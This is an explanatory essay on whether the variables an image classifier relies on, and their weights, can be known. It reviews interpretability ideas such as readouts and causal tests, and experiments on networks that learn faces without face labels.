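# Whether anyone can know which variables an image-recognition network uses, and how much each counts

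## What it means for an image network to use a variable and to weight it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a digital picture and returns a category, such as "dog" or "teapot". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters automatically, using a large collection of photographs that people have labeled with category names.

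The claim at issue is that nobody can know in practice which variables a network trained in this way uses, or in what proportion, even with a complete record of every training image. The reason given is that such a network may learn to tell faces from other things even though none of its training images is labeled "face".

The same worry arises in medicine. In Scientific American, the Oxford computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi suggested that a network trained on old mammograms, labelled by which women later developed breast cancer, could come to rely on markers of cancer that no doctor knows about. The claim goes further, from saying that a network's makers do not know which variables it uses to saying that nobody could find out. Experiments can test whether networks learn about faces without face labels, but whether the conclusion follows depends a good deal on what "variable", "use" and "know"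 mean.

### From pixels to category scores

A picture reaches the network as a list of numbers. A common format is 224 pixels by 224, with three numbers per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The first layer of neurons works on these. A neuron is a small computing unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

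output = φ(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the p's and b are parameters, and φ is the fixed function, often one that replaces any negative number with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without φ, the stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

In a convolutional network, a design made for images, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch, and the same few parameters are used for every patch, so one detector, or "channel", covers the whole picture. According to the physics paper *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), early layers usually respond to edges, blobs and changes of contrast, middle layers combine these into textures and repeated stripes, and deep layers form the patterns that best separate the categories. The network's representation of an image is the pattern of neuron outputs that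 the image produces. The last layer turns the final representation into one score per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score. The standard version of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories.

Training starts from random parameters. For each batch of images, the procedure compares the network's scores with the labels to compute a single number, the loss, which is larger when the labelled category gets a low score. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. After many rounds, the scores mostly agree with the labels.

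The label specifies what the last layer should output, but not what the neurons in earlier layers should detect. If detecting faces helped a network recognise the category "bow tie", training could produce a face detector even without a label for faces.

### A score whose coefficients anyone can read

Simpler programs seem to raise no such puzzle. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a formula that predicts a car's horsepower:

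horsepower = 2.466 × top speed − 13.13 × length + 0.063 × displacement − 206.9

Top speed is in miles per hour, length in metres, and displacement (the volume of the engine) in cubic centimetres. For a car 4.5 metres long with a two-litre engine and a top speed of 130 miles per hour, the formula gives about 181 horsepower. Anyone can see which variables the formula uses, and length appears to count most because it has by far the largest coefficient.

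That last step is a mistake, as Rousseeuw points out, because the coefficients depend on the units. Measuring length in centimetres shrinks its coefficient from −13.13 to −0.1313, and measuring displacement in litres raises its coefficient from 0.063 to 63. Every car still gets the same prediction, but the ranking reverses, from length, top speed, displacement to displacement, top speed, length.

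The usual correction is to multiply each coefficient by the variable's standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies from case to case. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a page in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, applies this to a model of wages in a 1985 survey. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, but after the correction age, experience and education have the largest, because age and experience range over decades while union membership is either 0 or 1. The corrected coefficients for age and experience are still unreliable because the two variables rise together in the data. Refitting the model on different portions of the survey can swap which of the two coefficients is positive and which is negative.

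The repair also depends on something outside the formula, because a standard deviation is calculated from a set of cases. Among cars of identical length, length explains none of the differences in predicted horsepower, whatever its coefficient. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) makes the related point that a variable may have a large effect on some hypothetical input and little importance for a typical one. So even for three variables, the question "in what proportion" has no answer until somebody specifies a measure and a set of cases, after which the answer can be calculated.

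A deep network doesn't even have coefficients like those of the linear model, in which one extra mile per hour adds 2.466 horsepower to the prediction for any car. Because of the nonlinear function φ, the effect of brightening one pixel depends on the values of the other pixels, so no fixed number in the parameters gives that pixel's effect.

### What counts as a variable

The list of variables is partly a matter of choice. Rousseeuw takes a formula that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan and replaces two of its inputs, the loan's duration in months and the number of clients responsible for it, with their sum and their difference. The predictions stay the same, but the contributions of the two new variables vary more than the total prediction and partly cancel each other. An analyst who saw only the second version would give a different account of what drives the predictions.

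Images allow a wider choice of what to count as a variable. One option is to count each pixel value. The network uses all 150,528 of them in its calculation, so listing its variables is trivial. But the list is nearly useless, because the same pixel falls on a dog's ear in one photograph and on the sky in the next. It is harder to determine how much each pixel counts towards a given score. Attribution methods try to do this by assigning every input a number for its contribution.

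People who ask what a network relies on usually mean properties they can name, such as colour, outline, texture or the presence of a face, rather than individual input numbers. Each of these properties depends on many pixels at once and must be defined before anyone can test for it. "Texture", for example, might mean dog fur, a small motif repeated across the picture, or surface noise.

A variable may also be a pattern that the network has learned to detect, whether or not people have a word for it. A commentary in Communications of the ACM discusses a successful dog classifier whose inner units do not seem to match a wet nose, ears or fur, and questions why anyone expected them to. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. The parameters correspond to the program's instructions,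 and neurons, or fixed combinations of neurons, correspond to its variables. The investigator has to work without the variable names, as anyone taking apart a compiled program does.

Olah concedes that it is hard to define such a learned pattern, or "feature". Limiting the term to properties people can put into words excludes any that humans do not understand. But if every function of the input counts, an arbitrary mixture such as a "car and cat detector" is as much a feature as a "car detector". Olah prefers to speak of the independent units into which a representation can be divided, but admits that this is fuzzier.

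A researcher can know a variable that the network uses in one of these senses but not in another. One researcher might show that a certain neuron raises the score for "dog" without being able to say what the neuron detects. Another might show that covering the faces in a set of photographs changes the scores, but not know which neurons are responsible.

### Present or used

The word "uses" raises a further difficulty. A researcher can train a small classifier on a finished network's representation, without changing the network's parameters, to detect whether a picture contains a face. This classifier is called a readout (or a probe). If it succeeds, the representation contains information about faces.

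Finding information about a variable inside a network is weak evidence that the network uses it, because everything a network could extract from a picture is already in the pixels. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separate four properties of an internal state. It may carry information, the information may be relevant to the system's goals, its format may suit later stages of processing, and those later stages may actually use it. Their example of a poor format is the output of the retina, which contains the identity of the object in view but in a form that a simple readout cannot pick up. Researchers usually keep readouts linear partly because a powerful enough readout could do the recognising itself.

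Information can be relevant and conveniently formatted and still have little effect on a network's answer. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested two networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 37.5% of AlexNet's and 28.4% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. Yet a readout on the last convolutional layer recovered the shape in 77.9% of cases for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

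The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the readout was trained on shape labels for these pictures and the original networks were not. Shape also had some influence on the networks' answers, since 28.4% is above zero. Still, the representations contained much more information about shape than the answers reflected.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and keeps a separate list of neuron outputs for each, to count black squares and rectangles. They then copied the outputs for one patch from a run on one picture into a run on another to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, a readout on an object's patch gave the right total more than 90% of the time, but copying those outputs had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the readout did poorly,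 but copying the outputs for a single object from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. This was one small network on artificial images, but it shows that a readout can detect information that has no effect on the answer and miss information that does.

In larger models too, a combination of neuron outputs can strongly affect the answer yet be a poor readout. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined one with a very strong effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles both images and text. It told two kinds of task apart only 54% of the time, while combinations picked at random averaged 82.5%.

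*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such findings using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions: whether A goes together with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence that answers one question does not settle the next, and reading a variable out of the network's internal activity answers only the first. A network uses a variable if changing that variable, with the rest held fixed, changes the output, so showing use requires more than an answer to the first question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing for use by removing or altering the information and checking whether later stages respond as expected. The importance of a variable is then the size of its effect,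 by whatever measure the investigator has stated.

### Who would have to know

The claim that nobody can know which variables a network uses covers people with different levels of access to it. The developer has the most, with the training images, the training program and every parameter. Duede and Davey (2024) observe in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the training procedure is not mysterious, since students in a first course often write one themselves. But the trained network can still be opaque to the developer, who can look up any parameter in it yet may be unable to state the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.

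An outside auditor may have much less access. Some auditors can only submit pictures and read the scores, so they can test altered photographs but can't copy neuron outputs from one run to another. Others get the parameters, a record of the training data, or both. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the effect of limited access with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only somebody with a magnet can tell which is which.

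The remaining candidate is the network itself. An ordinary image classifier outputs only category scores, so it cannot report on its own workings. A network that also produces text can output sentences about what it relied on, but those sentences may or may not be accurate.

There are roughly four views on the claim. Some philosophers and computer scientists accept it because they think a trained network is too large and tangled for anyone to survey. Experimenters who alter images and record how the scores change think they can measure which properties matter. Researchers who study individual neurons and their combinations think the learned patterns can be found by looking inside the network. Others reject the demand to say how much each variable counts, because equally defensible measures of importance give different numbers for the same network and picture.

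## Can a network classify faces without labelled faces?

"Classifying faces" can mean at least four things. A network may contain a neuron whose output is higher for pictures with a face than for pictures without one. It may tell faces from other objects. It may tell individuals apart, grouping two photographs of the same woman and separating them from one of her sister. Or it may name people. A network cannot output a person's name unless a label or caption has supplied it. Only experiments can show whether a network can do the other three without labelled faces, and the answers differ.

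The premise requires only that no label in the training data is "face". The pictures can still contain any number of faces. Some researchers have tested this case, while others have also removed the faces from the pictures.

### Faces that nobody labelled

Most of the networks in this debate learned from ImageNet, which contains many faces. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues ran a commercial face detector over 1,431,093 of its images and had online workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. Only three of the 1,000 categories describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Most of the faces are incidental, belonging to people who are wearing, playing or sitting on the labelled object. In 106 categories, more than half the images contain a face. Faces appear in 59% of images in the clothing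 categories, 48% in the musical instrument categories and under 2% in the bird categories.

An ordinary ImageNet network processes several hundred thousand faces in training without receiving a label for them, and in some categories a face is a useful clue to the right answer. Yang and colleagues trained fifteen networks with every face blurred in both the training and test pictures. The share of test pictures whose correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring answers fell on average only from 89.1% to 88.6%. With grey boxes over the faces, it fell to 88.4%. The large drops were for objects on or near the face, such as masks (8.7 percentage points) and harmonicas (8.9), where the blur also hides part of the object. Networks evidently don't need faces to recognise ImageNet's categories, but an ordinary network may still use them, because a network trained without one clue can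 learn to rely on another.

The best-known early evidence for an unlabelled face detector came from a network that had no labels of any kind. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion parameters on them. Each of the network's three stages had to reconstruct its own input, and the loss for a stage had two parts:

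loss = (squared difference between input and reconstruction) + 0.1 × (total output of small groups of neurons)

Neither part of the training objective refers to faces. The first part rewards neurons that preserve enough information to rebuild the input, and the second penalises activity so that only a few groups of neurons respond strongly to any one picture.

Le and colleagues then tested each neuron on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of which showed faces, and tried 20 cut-off values for each neuron. The best neuron separated faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. The researchers also computed the input that activated the best neuron most strongly, and it looked like a face.

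A neuron can therefore learn to respond to faces without labels, although this one misclassified nearly one picture in five. The training pictures did need to include faces. When Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a detector found a face and retrained the network, the best neuron classified only 72.5% of pictures correctly, slightly fewer than the best linear filter.

### Taking the faces out of the pictures

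Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, tried the same removal on ImageNet, much more carefully. After an automatic screening of its 1,281,167 training images, two people independently checked the images, and the researchers discarded any in which either person saw a human or primate face, a cartoon face, or a human-like artwork or artefact. They also dropped every category left with fewer than 640 images. They then trained AlexNet from scratch on the remaining 662,619 images in 736 categories and compared it with a normal AlexNet trained on the full collection.

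To test the two networks, the researchers cut off the final layers and trained new readouts on the output of the last convolutional layer. One readout was trained on 70 examples of each category to sort pictures into faces and 204 kinds of object. Another was trained on 250 photographs of each of 133 people to sort photographs by person. They then repeated the procedure with ResNet-18, a deeper network.

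| Test | AlexNet, no faces in training | Normal AlexNet | ResNet-18, no faces in training | Normal ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces recognised as faces | 86.5% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Individuals told apart | 69.3% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 59.8% |

Guessing would give about 0.5% on the first test and 0.75% on the second. The face-deprived AlexNet, which had never processed a face, scored a few points lower than the normal one at recognising faces but slightly higher at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how the two networks represented faces. In the normal AlexNet, faces lay close together and far from other things, which made a face easy to separate from a teapot but harder to separate from another face. In the face-deprived AlexNet, faces resembled one another less and bowling pins more.

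The comparison is imperfect. Xu and colleagues removed 48% of the images and a quarter of the categories, far more than the 17% of images in which Yang and colleagues found human faces. They had no control network trained with as many images removed at random, so some of the difference between the networks may come from the smaller training set. Their screening covered humans, primates and cartoons, so the faces of dogs and cats presumably stayed in. All the test faces came from one collection of photographs and the objects from another, so a readout could have used differences in framing or setting. The test with individuals avoids that problem because all 133 people came from a single collection, though hair, clothes and backgrounds may have helped to tell them apart.

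### How much a face-selective neuron shows

A readout draws on thousands of neurons at once. Xu and colleagues also looked for single channels that responded more to faces than to any of the 204 kinds of object. They found two in the face-deprived AlexNet and four in the normal one. Five more face-deprived networks, trained from different random starts, each had one or two.

That is a small number. The layer has 256 channels and the test had 205 categories, so one or two channels would respond most strongly to faces by chance. The researchers' statistical test shows that the preference is stable across pictures, but not that training built a face detector. The strength of the preference is more informative. In the normal network, the face-selective channels responded on average 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the next category, compared with only 1.29 times in the face-deprived network.

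This fits the drop that Le and colleagues saw when they removed the faces from their video frames. Similarly, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) report in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that monkeys reared without seeing faces lacked the usual face-selective brain regions.

Some neurons in a network respond selectively to faces without any training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) filled AlexNet with random parameters and ran pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs through it. In the last convolutional layer, about 250 of the 43,264 neurons (counting each position of a channel as a separate neuron) responded more to faces than to the other pictures. They also responded more to faces when tested with four new sets of face pictures. The response depended on the arrangement of the whole face, since scrambled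 faces produced no stronger response than ordinary objects.

A neuron is more likely to respond most strongly to faces when the alternatives are hands, horns, flowers and chairs than when they are 204 categories. When Baek and colleagues ran ImageNet's 1,000 categories through random networks, they found selective neurons for 39 of them, including gazanias, a kind of daisy. Such neurons were most likely to exist for objects with a simple, consistent layout, which faces have.

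When Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on 500 categories without recognisable faces, its face neurons became less selective than those of the untrained network. Training on ordinary ImageNet also lowered their selectivity, which rose only when the team added face pictures to the training data. Xu and colleagues argue that experience of other objects is enough to produce a face-selective channel, but these results suggest that a little selectivity exists before training and that experience of other objects reduces it. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because Xu and colleagues counted whole channels and had no untrained network in their comparison. Still, anyone who finds a face-selective neuron in a trained network should first check how many an untrained network has.

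### Upside-down faces

People recognise upright faces much better than inverted ones, and inversion makes less difference for other objects. Psychologists treat this inversion effect as a sign that the brain processes faces in a special way, as whole configurations instead of collections of parts. To test for this effect, Xu and colleagues ran 20 faces through their networks, both upright and inverted. In the normal AlexNet, the two most face-selective channels responded more strongly to the upright faces. They found no reliable difference in the face-deprived network.

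Baek and colleagues found that neurons in networks with random parameters responded more weakly to inverted faces than to upright ones. Some drop is to be expected, because they had selected those neurons by their response to upright faces.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) directly challenged Xu's result in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They took five standard pretrained networks (VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-169), froze everything except the last layer, and trained that layer on 12,880 pictures of faces and 12,658 of objects. All five networks then sorted new pictures with more than 97% accuracy. Turning a face upside down made them 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to classify it as a face, while turning an object upside down made little difference. The networks also classified as faces 13% to 20% of photographs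 of face-like objects, such as a piece of food in which people see a face, compared with 5% to 7% of photographs of ordinary objects.

Zhao and colleagues write that these networks had never processed a face before their last layer was retrained. If true, this would cast doubt on Xu's finding. Their reason is that faces were blurred in the ImageNet pictures used for pretraining, and they cite a notice dated 11 March 2021 (ImageNet, 2021).

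The parameters are older than that and come from torchvision, the image library of the software framework PyTorch. The release notes in NewReleases' *github pytorch/vision v0.1.6*, from about 2017, list downloadable parameters for AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, and *github pytorch/vision v0.1.8*, also on NewReleases, adds DenseNet. A changelog on PyPI, the public index of Python software, has an entry dated 22 July 2017 for torchvision's pretrained models.

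The published error rates suggest that PyTorch did not replace the parameters later. PyTorch's early documentation gives errors of 30.98%, 30.07% and 28.41% for VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-16. Its later documentation gives accuracies of 69.020%, 69.928% and 71.592%, which are equivalent after rounding. Retraining on altered pictures would almost certainly have changed these figures. The match covers only three of the five networks, so PyTorch could still have retrained ResNet-101 or DenseNet-169 later.

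At least for the VGG networks, then, Zhao and colleagues' first experiment tested training without face labels on pictures that contained many faces. Xu and colleagues took their normal AlexNet from the same library, as their example of a network with experience of faces, and it too had an inversion effect.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to what they wanted in their second experiment, where they trained the same five designs from scratch on Caltech-256, a smaller collection with 256 categories. Eight assistants removed 12 categories related to humans, along with people who appeared by chance in the others. One version of the training set kept the animals, and the other also excluded 48 animal categories and any stray animals elsewhere. Four of the five designs still had an inversion effect, and leaving out the animals weakened it by only 1.5 percentage points on average.

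So exposure to human faces cannot be the whole explanation. The most likely remaining source is the retrained last layer. Zhao and colleagues trained it on faces that were presumably almost all upright, and any classifier trained on upright examples should do worse on inverted ones. Xu and colleagues measured their channels before any such training, so the two teams were measuring different things.

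The Caltech-256 networks were also much worse at detecting faces. Those trained without animals classified 24% to 41% of ordinary objects as faces when tested on a collection they had not been trained on. The rate was only 2 to 11 percentage points higher for face-like objects, and for VGG-11 and VGG-16 the difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because the faces and objects used to train the last layer came from two different collections. The last layer can score well by telling those collections apart and then fail on a third. Zhao and colleagues standardised the size and colour values of their pictures to prevent this, but that does not remove differences in framing and setting.

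### Where the labels come in

Each network discussed so far needed a readout to classify faces, and the readout's parameters were set using labelled faces. Xu and colleagues used 70 labelled faces for the first test and 33,250 labelled portraits for the second. Zhao and colleagues used 12,880 labelled faces, and Baek and colleagues used a few dozen.

Le and colleagues did not train a readout, but they used a labelled test set to choose the most accurate neuron and its cut-off value, then reported its accuracy on the same pictures. Without the labels, they would not have known which neuron to read. They searched their linear filters in a similar way, so the comparison between the neuron's 81.7% and the filters' 74% is reasonably fair.

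The readout may account for much of the result in Xu and colleagues' experiment. It had two layers, and the first alone had about 177 million parameters (43,264 inputs times 4,096 outputs). Since Baek and colleagues could detect faces from the representation in an untrained network, a readout on an untrained AlexNet might also have scored well above chance in Xu's test. Xu and colleagues didn't try it, so nobody can say how much of the 86.5% is due to the network's training on other objects. Zhao and colleagues' method is stricter, because the last layer of their networks has only a few thousand parameters for each possible answer, but they applied it to face-free training only with the small Caltech-256 collection.

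In a related full-scale test, Yang and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet with the faces covered and trained them further on 5,000 labelled headshots to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. Most did about as well as networks first trained on the original pictures. VGG-13 reached an average precision of 58.2 out of 100 after training with covered faces, 58.4 after training on the originals, and 47.2 without any ImageNet training. AlexNet scored three points lower with covered faces than with the originals. However, the further training can change parameters throughout the network, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned their face features only at that stage.

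The premise about faces therefore holds, with a qualification. A network trained without face labels can still learn a representation that contains the information needed to tell faces from other things, and Xu's results suggest that this is true even when the training pictures contain no human faces. Turning the representation into a classifier did require labelled faces, although 70 were enough.

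The evidence for recognising individuals is weaker than the percentages suggest. Xu and colleagues gave the readout 250 labelled photographs of each person before testing it on new photographs of the same people. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with 1,000 people. On average, their ImageNet networks picked the right person 34% of the time and their Caltech-256 networks 20%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Both experiments tested whether the readout could recognise people whose identities it had already learned, which is close to the fourth ability except that the name is missing. Neither tested whether the representation would group photographs of strangers by person without labelled examples of them.

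This result is evidence both for and against the larger claim. Networks can evidently represent variables that no label names, and faces are unlikely to be the only one. But the labelled examples used to build the face classifier also reveal that the network distinguishes faces. Anybody with 70 photographs of faces and access to a network's neuron outputs can run the same test. Variables are harder to discover when nobody has thought to collect examples of them.

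### Captions in place of labels

Some newer models seem to work without the readout. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list is close to its own caption's list. To use CLIP as a classifier without training anything on labelled faces, somebody writes a short text for each category, such as "a human face", and the program picks the text whose list is closest to the picture's.

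Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested how much such answers depend on a face. They used 500 portraits of real people and 4,536 photographs of objects that look like faces. They cut out the face-like region of each object and made two altered versions of it, one with its tiles shuffled to destroy the arrangement and one that was a patch of its average colour. The program classified each picture as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The table gives the share of pictures that the smaller of two CLIP models classified as "human", for three wordings of the categories.

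| Wording | Real faces | Face-like objects | Same objects, shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text each; "other" is "none of the above" | 70.6% | 17.9% | 86.4% | 30.4% |
| One text each; "other" is "not a face" | 97.2% | 13.4% | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Four texts each; "other" describes faceless objects and textures | 69.8% | 43.4% | 22.6% | 0.0% |

With the second wording, CLIP recognises 97.2% of real faces, but it also assigns most patches of plain colour to "human". It has to return one of the texts even when none fits well, and "not a face" doesn't describe anything a picture could resemble. With the third wording, CLIP assigns most of the shuffled and plain pictures to "other", so its answer depends on the arrangement, but it misses three in ten real faces.

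Chen and colleagues found the same spread among models that produce written answers. SmolVLM output "human" for 93% of real faces and for almost none of the shuffled or plain pictures. Qwen2-VL output "human" for every real face and every plain patch, and also when the researchers supplied no picture.

Captions can thus replace the labelled readout, at least in a model like SmolVLM, but it is less clear that they replace labels. A caption such as "woman smiling at the camera" describes what the picture contains, much as a label does, and a model can connect the words "human face" with pictures only because people wrote captions of that kind. Chen and colleagues similarly say that several models tend to treat any face as human because faces in captioned pictures usually belong to people. Captions can also include people's names, so a model can learn to name people without a separate list of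 labelled portraits.

An experimenter also relies on labels when they try several wordings on labelled portraits and keep the most accurate one, as Le and colleagues did with neurons.

### What would settle the rest

The Caltech-256 networks come closest to replicating Xu's experiment, but they differ in the training pictures, the readout and how inversion was measured. Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models' answers and did not vary the training data.

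A better test would start from the face annotations that Yang and colleagues made. Researchers could train the same network design on three versions of ImageNet: the original, one with every face covered, and one without any images that contain faces. They could repeat each training run from several random starts. A fourth version, with as many images removed at random, would show how much of any difference comes from having less data. They could also test an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

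For each network, researchers could first sort the representation into clusters without labels, then use labels to check whether one cluster consists mainly of faces. If one does, the network has separated faces from other things by itself, and a person only has to name the cluster. Researchers could also train small linear readouts with one, ten and 70 labelled faces, taking the faces and the other pictures from the same collection. For individuals, the natural measure is whether two photographs of the same stranger are closer together in the representation than photographs of two different strangers. Researchers would also need to measure the inversion effect twice, once directly on the neurons and once through a readout trained on faces at every angle.

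Even a complete set of such results would leave open whether the network uses faces when it scores its own categories.

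## The view that the variables cannot be known in practice

People who think that nobody can know a network's variables worry less about faces than about variables for which nobody has a word or a collection of examples. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training adjusts the parameters only to lower the loss, so the network forms its own variables and nobody chooses them.
2. The loss doesn't reward variables that match human words. A neuron may respond to a mixture of edges, colours and textures that has no name.
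3. There are millions of parameters, and the effect of each depends on the others, so nobody can go through them all and keep the calculation in mind.
4. An expert who can look up every parameter therefore still can't say what the network relies on, or how much each thing counts.

In a 2021 review of face-recognition networks, the psychologist Alice O'Toole and the computer scientist Carlos Castillo came to a similar conclusion. They argue that nobody can understand these networks' high-level representations of faces as a set of interpretable features. On this view, there is no reason to expect one neuron for the width of the nose and another for the shape of the chin. This is compatible with successful readouts, which combine many neurons at once, but it conflicts with the view, now held by some researchers, that a network can be read neuron by neuron.

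### Two kinds of opacity

Philosophers usually call the expert's predicament "epistemic opacity", a term from Paul Humphreys. In his sense, a process is epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot possibly know all the factors that bear on whether the claims drawn from it are justified. A network could therefore be opaque even if researchers knew most of what drives its answers.

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say on inspection why, in general, it produces the outputs it does from its inputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot say on inspection how its training data led to its parameters. Søgaard compares these to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients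 with the same symptoms had cancer.

The claim about variables mainly concerns inference-opacity. Training-opacity matters for the part about documented training images, because training on the same images in a different order can produce different parameters.

### Which property is to blame

Critics have blamed the opacity of neural networks on five properties: their size, their use of continuous numbers, their nonlinear functions, their intermediate variables with no defined meaning, and their training on small batches of data whose order matters. Søgaard uses thought experiments to assess these properties, adding one to a model that people can understand and asking whether they could still understand it. Søgaard doesn't test this with actual people.

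The starting models are small decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions, and small naive Bayes classifiers, which combine one probability for each input. One tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in category 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in category 0. This rule is nonlinear, because adding a fixed score for color to a fixed score for shape can't give the right answers, but it is easy to follow. Naive Bayes classifiers use continuous numbers, so continuity doesn't make a model opaque either.

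Stacking nonlinear steps, as a network does, makes the work longer but not hopeless. Søgaard gives an example with two steps. The first replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it alone. The outcome is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that. A reader who loses track after twenty such steps does so because there are so many of them.

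The starting models do become opaque when they are large. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier judges film reviews by their words. When a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can say that the four outweigh the two. In a much longer review, more words matter than anyone can hold in short-term memory. The same is true of the questions in a decision tree with a million nested questions. But size does not make these models training-opaque, because anyone can still calculate each probability from the training data.

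Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if it was trained in batches and nobody recorded their order, since each parameter may depend on thousands of examples in sequence. But this can't explain why a finished network is hard to understand. The random numbers that training starts from could, by an enormous coincidence, be identical to the parameters of a trained network. The two networks would then be equally hard to understand, although one of them had no training history.

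The intermediate variables matter most for the argument, because its first two steps are about them. Søgaard compares them to mass, which is shorthand for volume times density. A small decision tree that uses mass is no harder to understand than one that uses volume and density. If that is right, people can understand variables that a network has created, provided there are few of them.

The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because mass has a name and a place in physics. Someone could have the exact formula for a network's intermediate variable and still not know what it stands for. Even in a small network, the mismatch between the variables and human words is an obstacle for anyone who wants to name them.

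A very long calculation can be transparent if a short set of rules generates it. Duede and Davey discuss the 1977 computer proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbours match. The mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a computer check 1,834 cases, which took more than a month, and no human can go through all the steps. Yet they could say at any moment what the program was doing and why, because it followed rules they had written. If a trained neural network had judged the same cases, they could have said which case it was working on but not how it was judging it.

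A trained network may also follow a shorter set of rules that nobody has extracted. Søgaard notes that researchers can often delete 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left. People can write a shorter summary, but it would be less faithful to the network. This evidence doesn't establish whether a description that is both short and faithful exists.

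### "Upon inspection"

The argument is weakest in its reliance on the words "upon inspection", which appear in both of Søgaard's definitions. A pharmacologist may be unable to tell from a drug's chemical formula that it lowers blood pressure, but can find out by giving it to patients. Similarly, an expert who learns nothing from a list of parameters can train a readout, change the picture, or copy neuron outputs from one run to another. The definitions exclude these experiments, so a network can be inference-opaque even when researchers can use them to learn a good deal about what it uses.

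Søgaard's comparison of networks with people supports the same conclusion. In the example, a doctor's sleep-apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When the next patient with bushy eyebrows gets the same diagnosis, nobody else can tell whether the eyebrows influenced it, and the doctor may not know either. But an investigator can print out every step of a network's calculation. For Søgaard, the only obstacle to understanding that calculation is that there is too much of it.

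How much detail an investigator needs also depends on the question. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. A person can understand how mild preferences could segregate a city without tracking a particular coin or knowing which programming language runs the simulation. Sullivan concludes that not knowing a model's inner details doesn't by itself prevent scientists from using the model to understand the world.

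Sullivan separates this from the question of how the model itself works, which requires more detail. Which variables a network uses is a question about the model, so the argument doesn't directly apply. But someone who asks whether a network relies on faces does not need to know the role of every parameter, just as someone who asks why the board became segregated does not need to know every move.

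### Race in X-rays

The argument for this view has so far relied on what people can't learn by looking. It would be stronger if capable researchers had also run experiments and still failed to find what a network uses. The best example of such a failure is from radiology.

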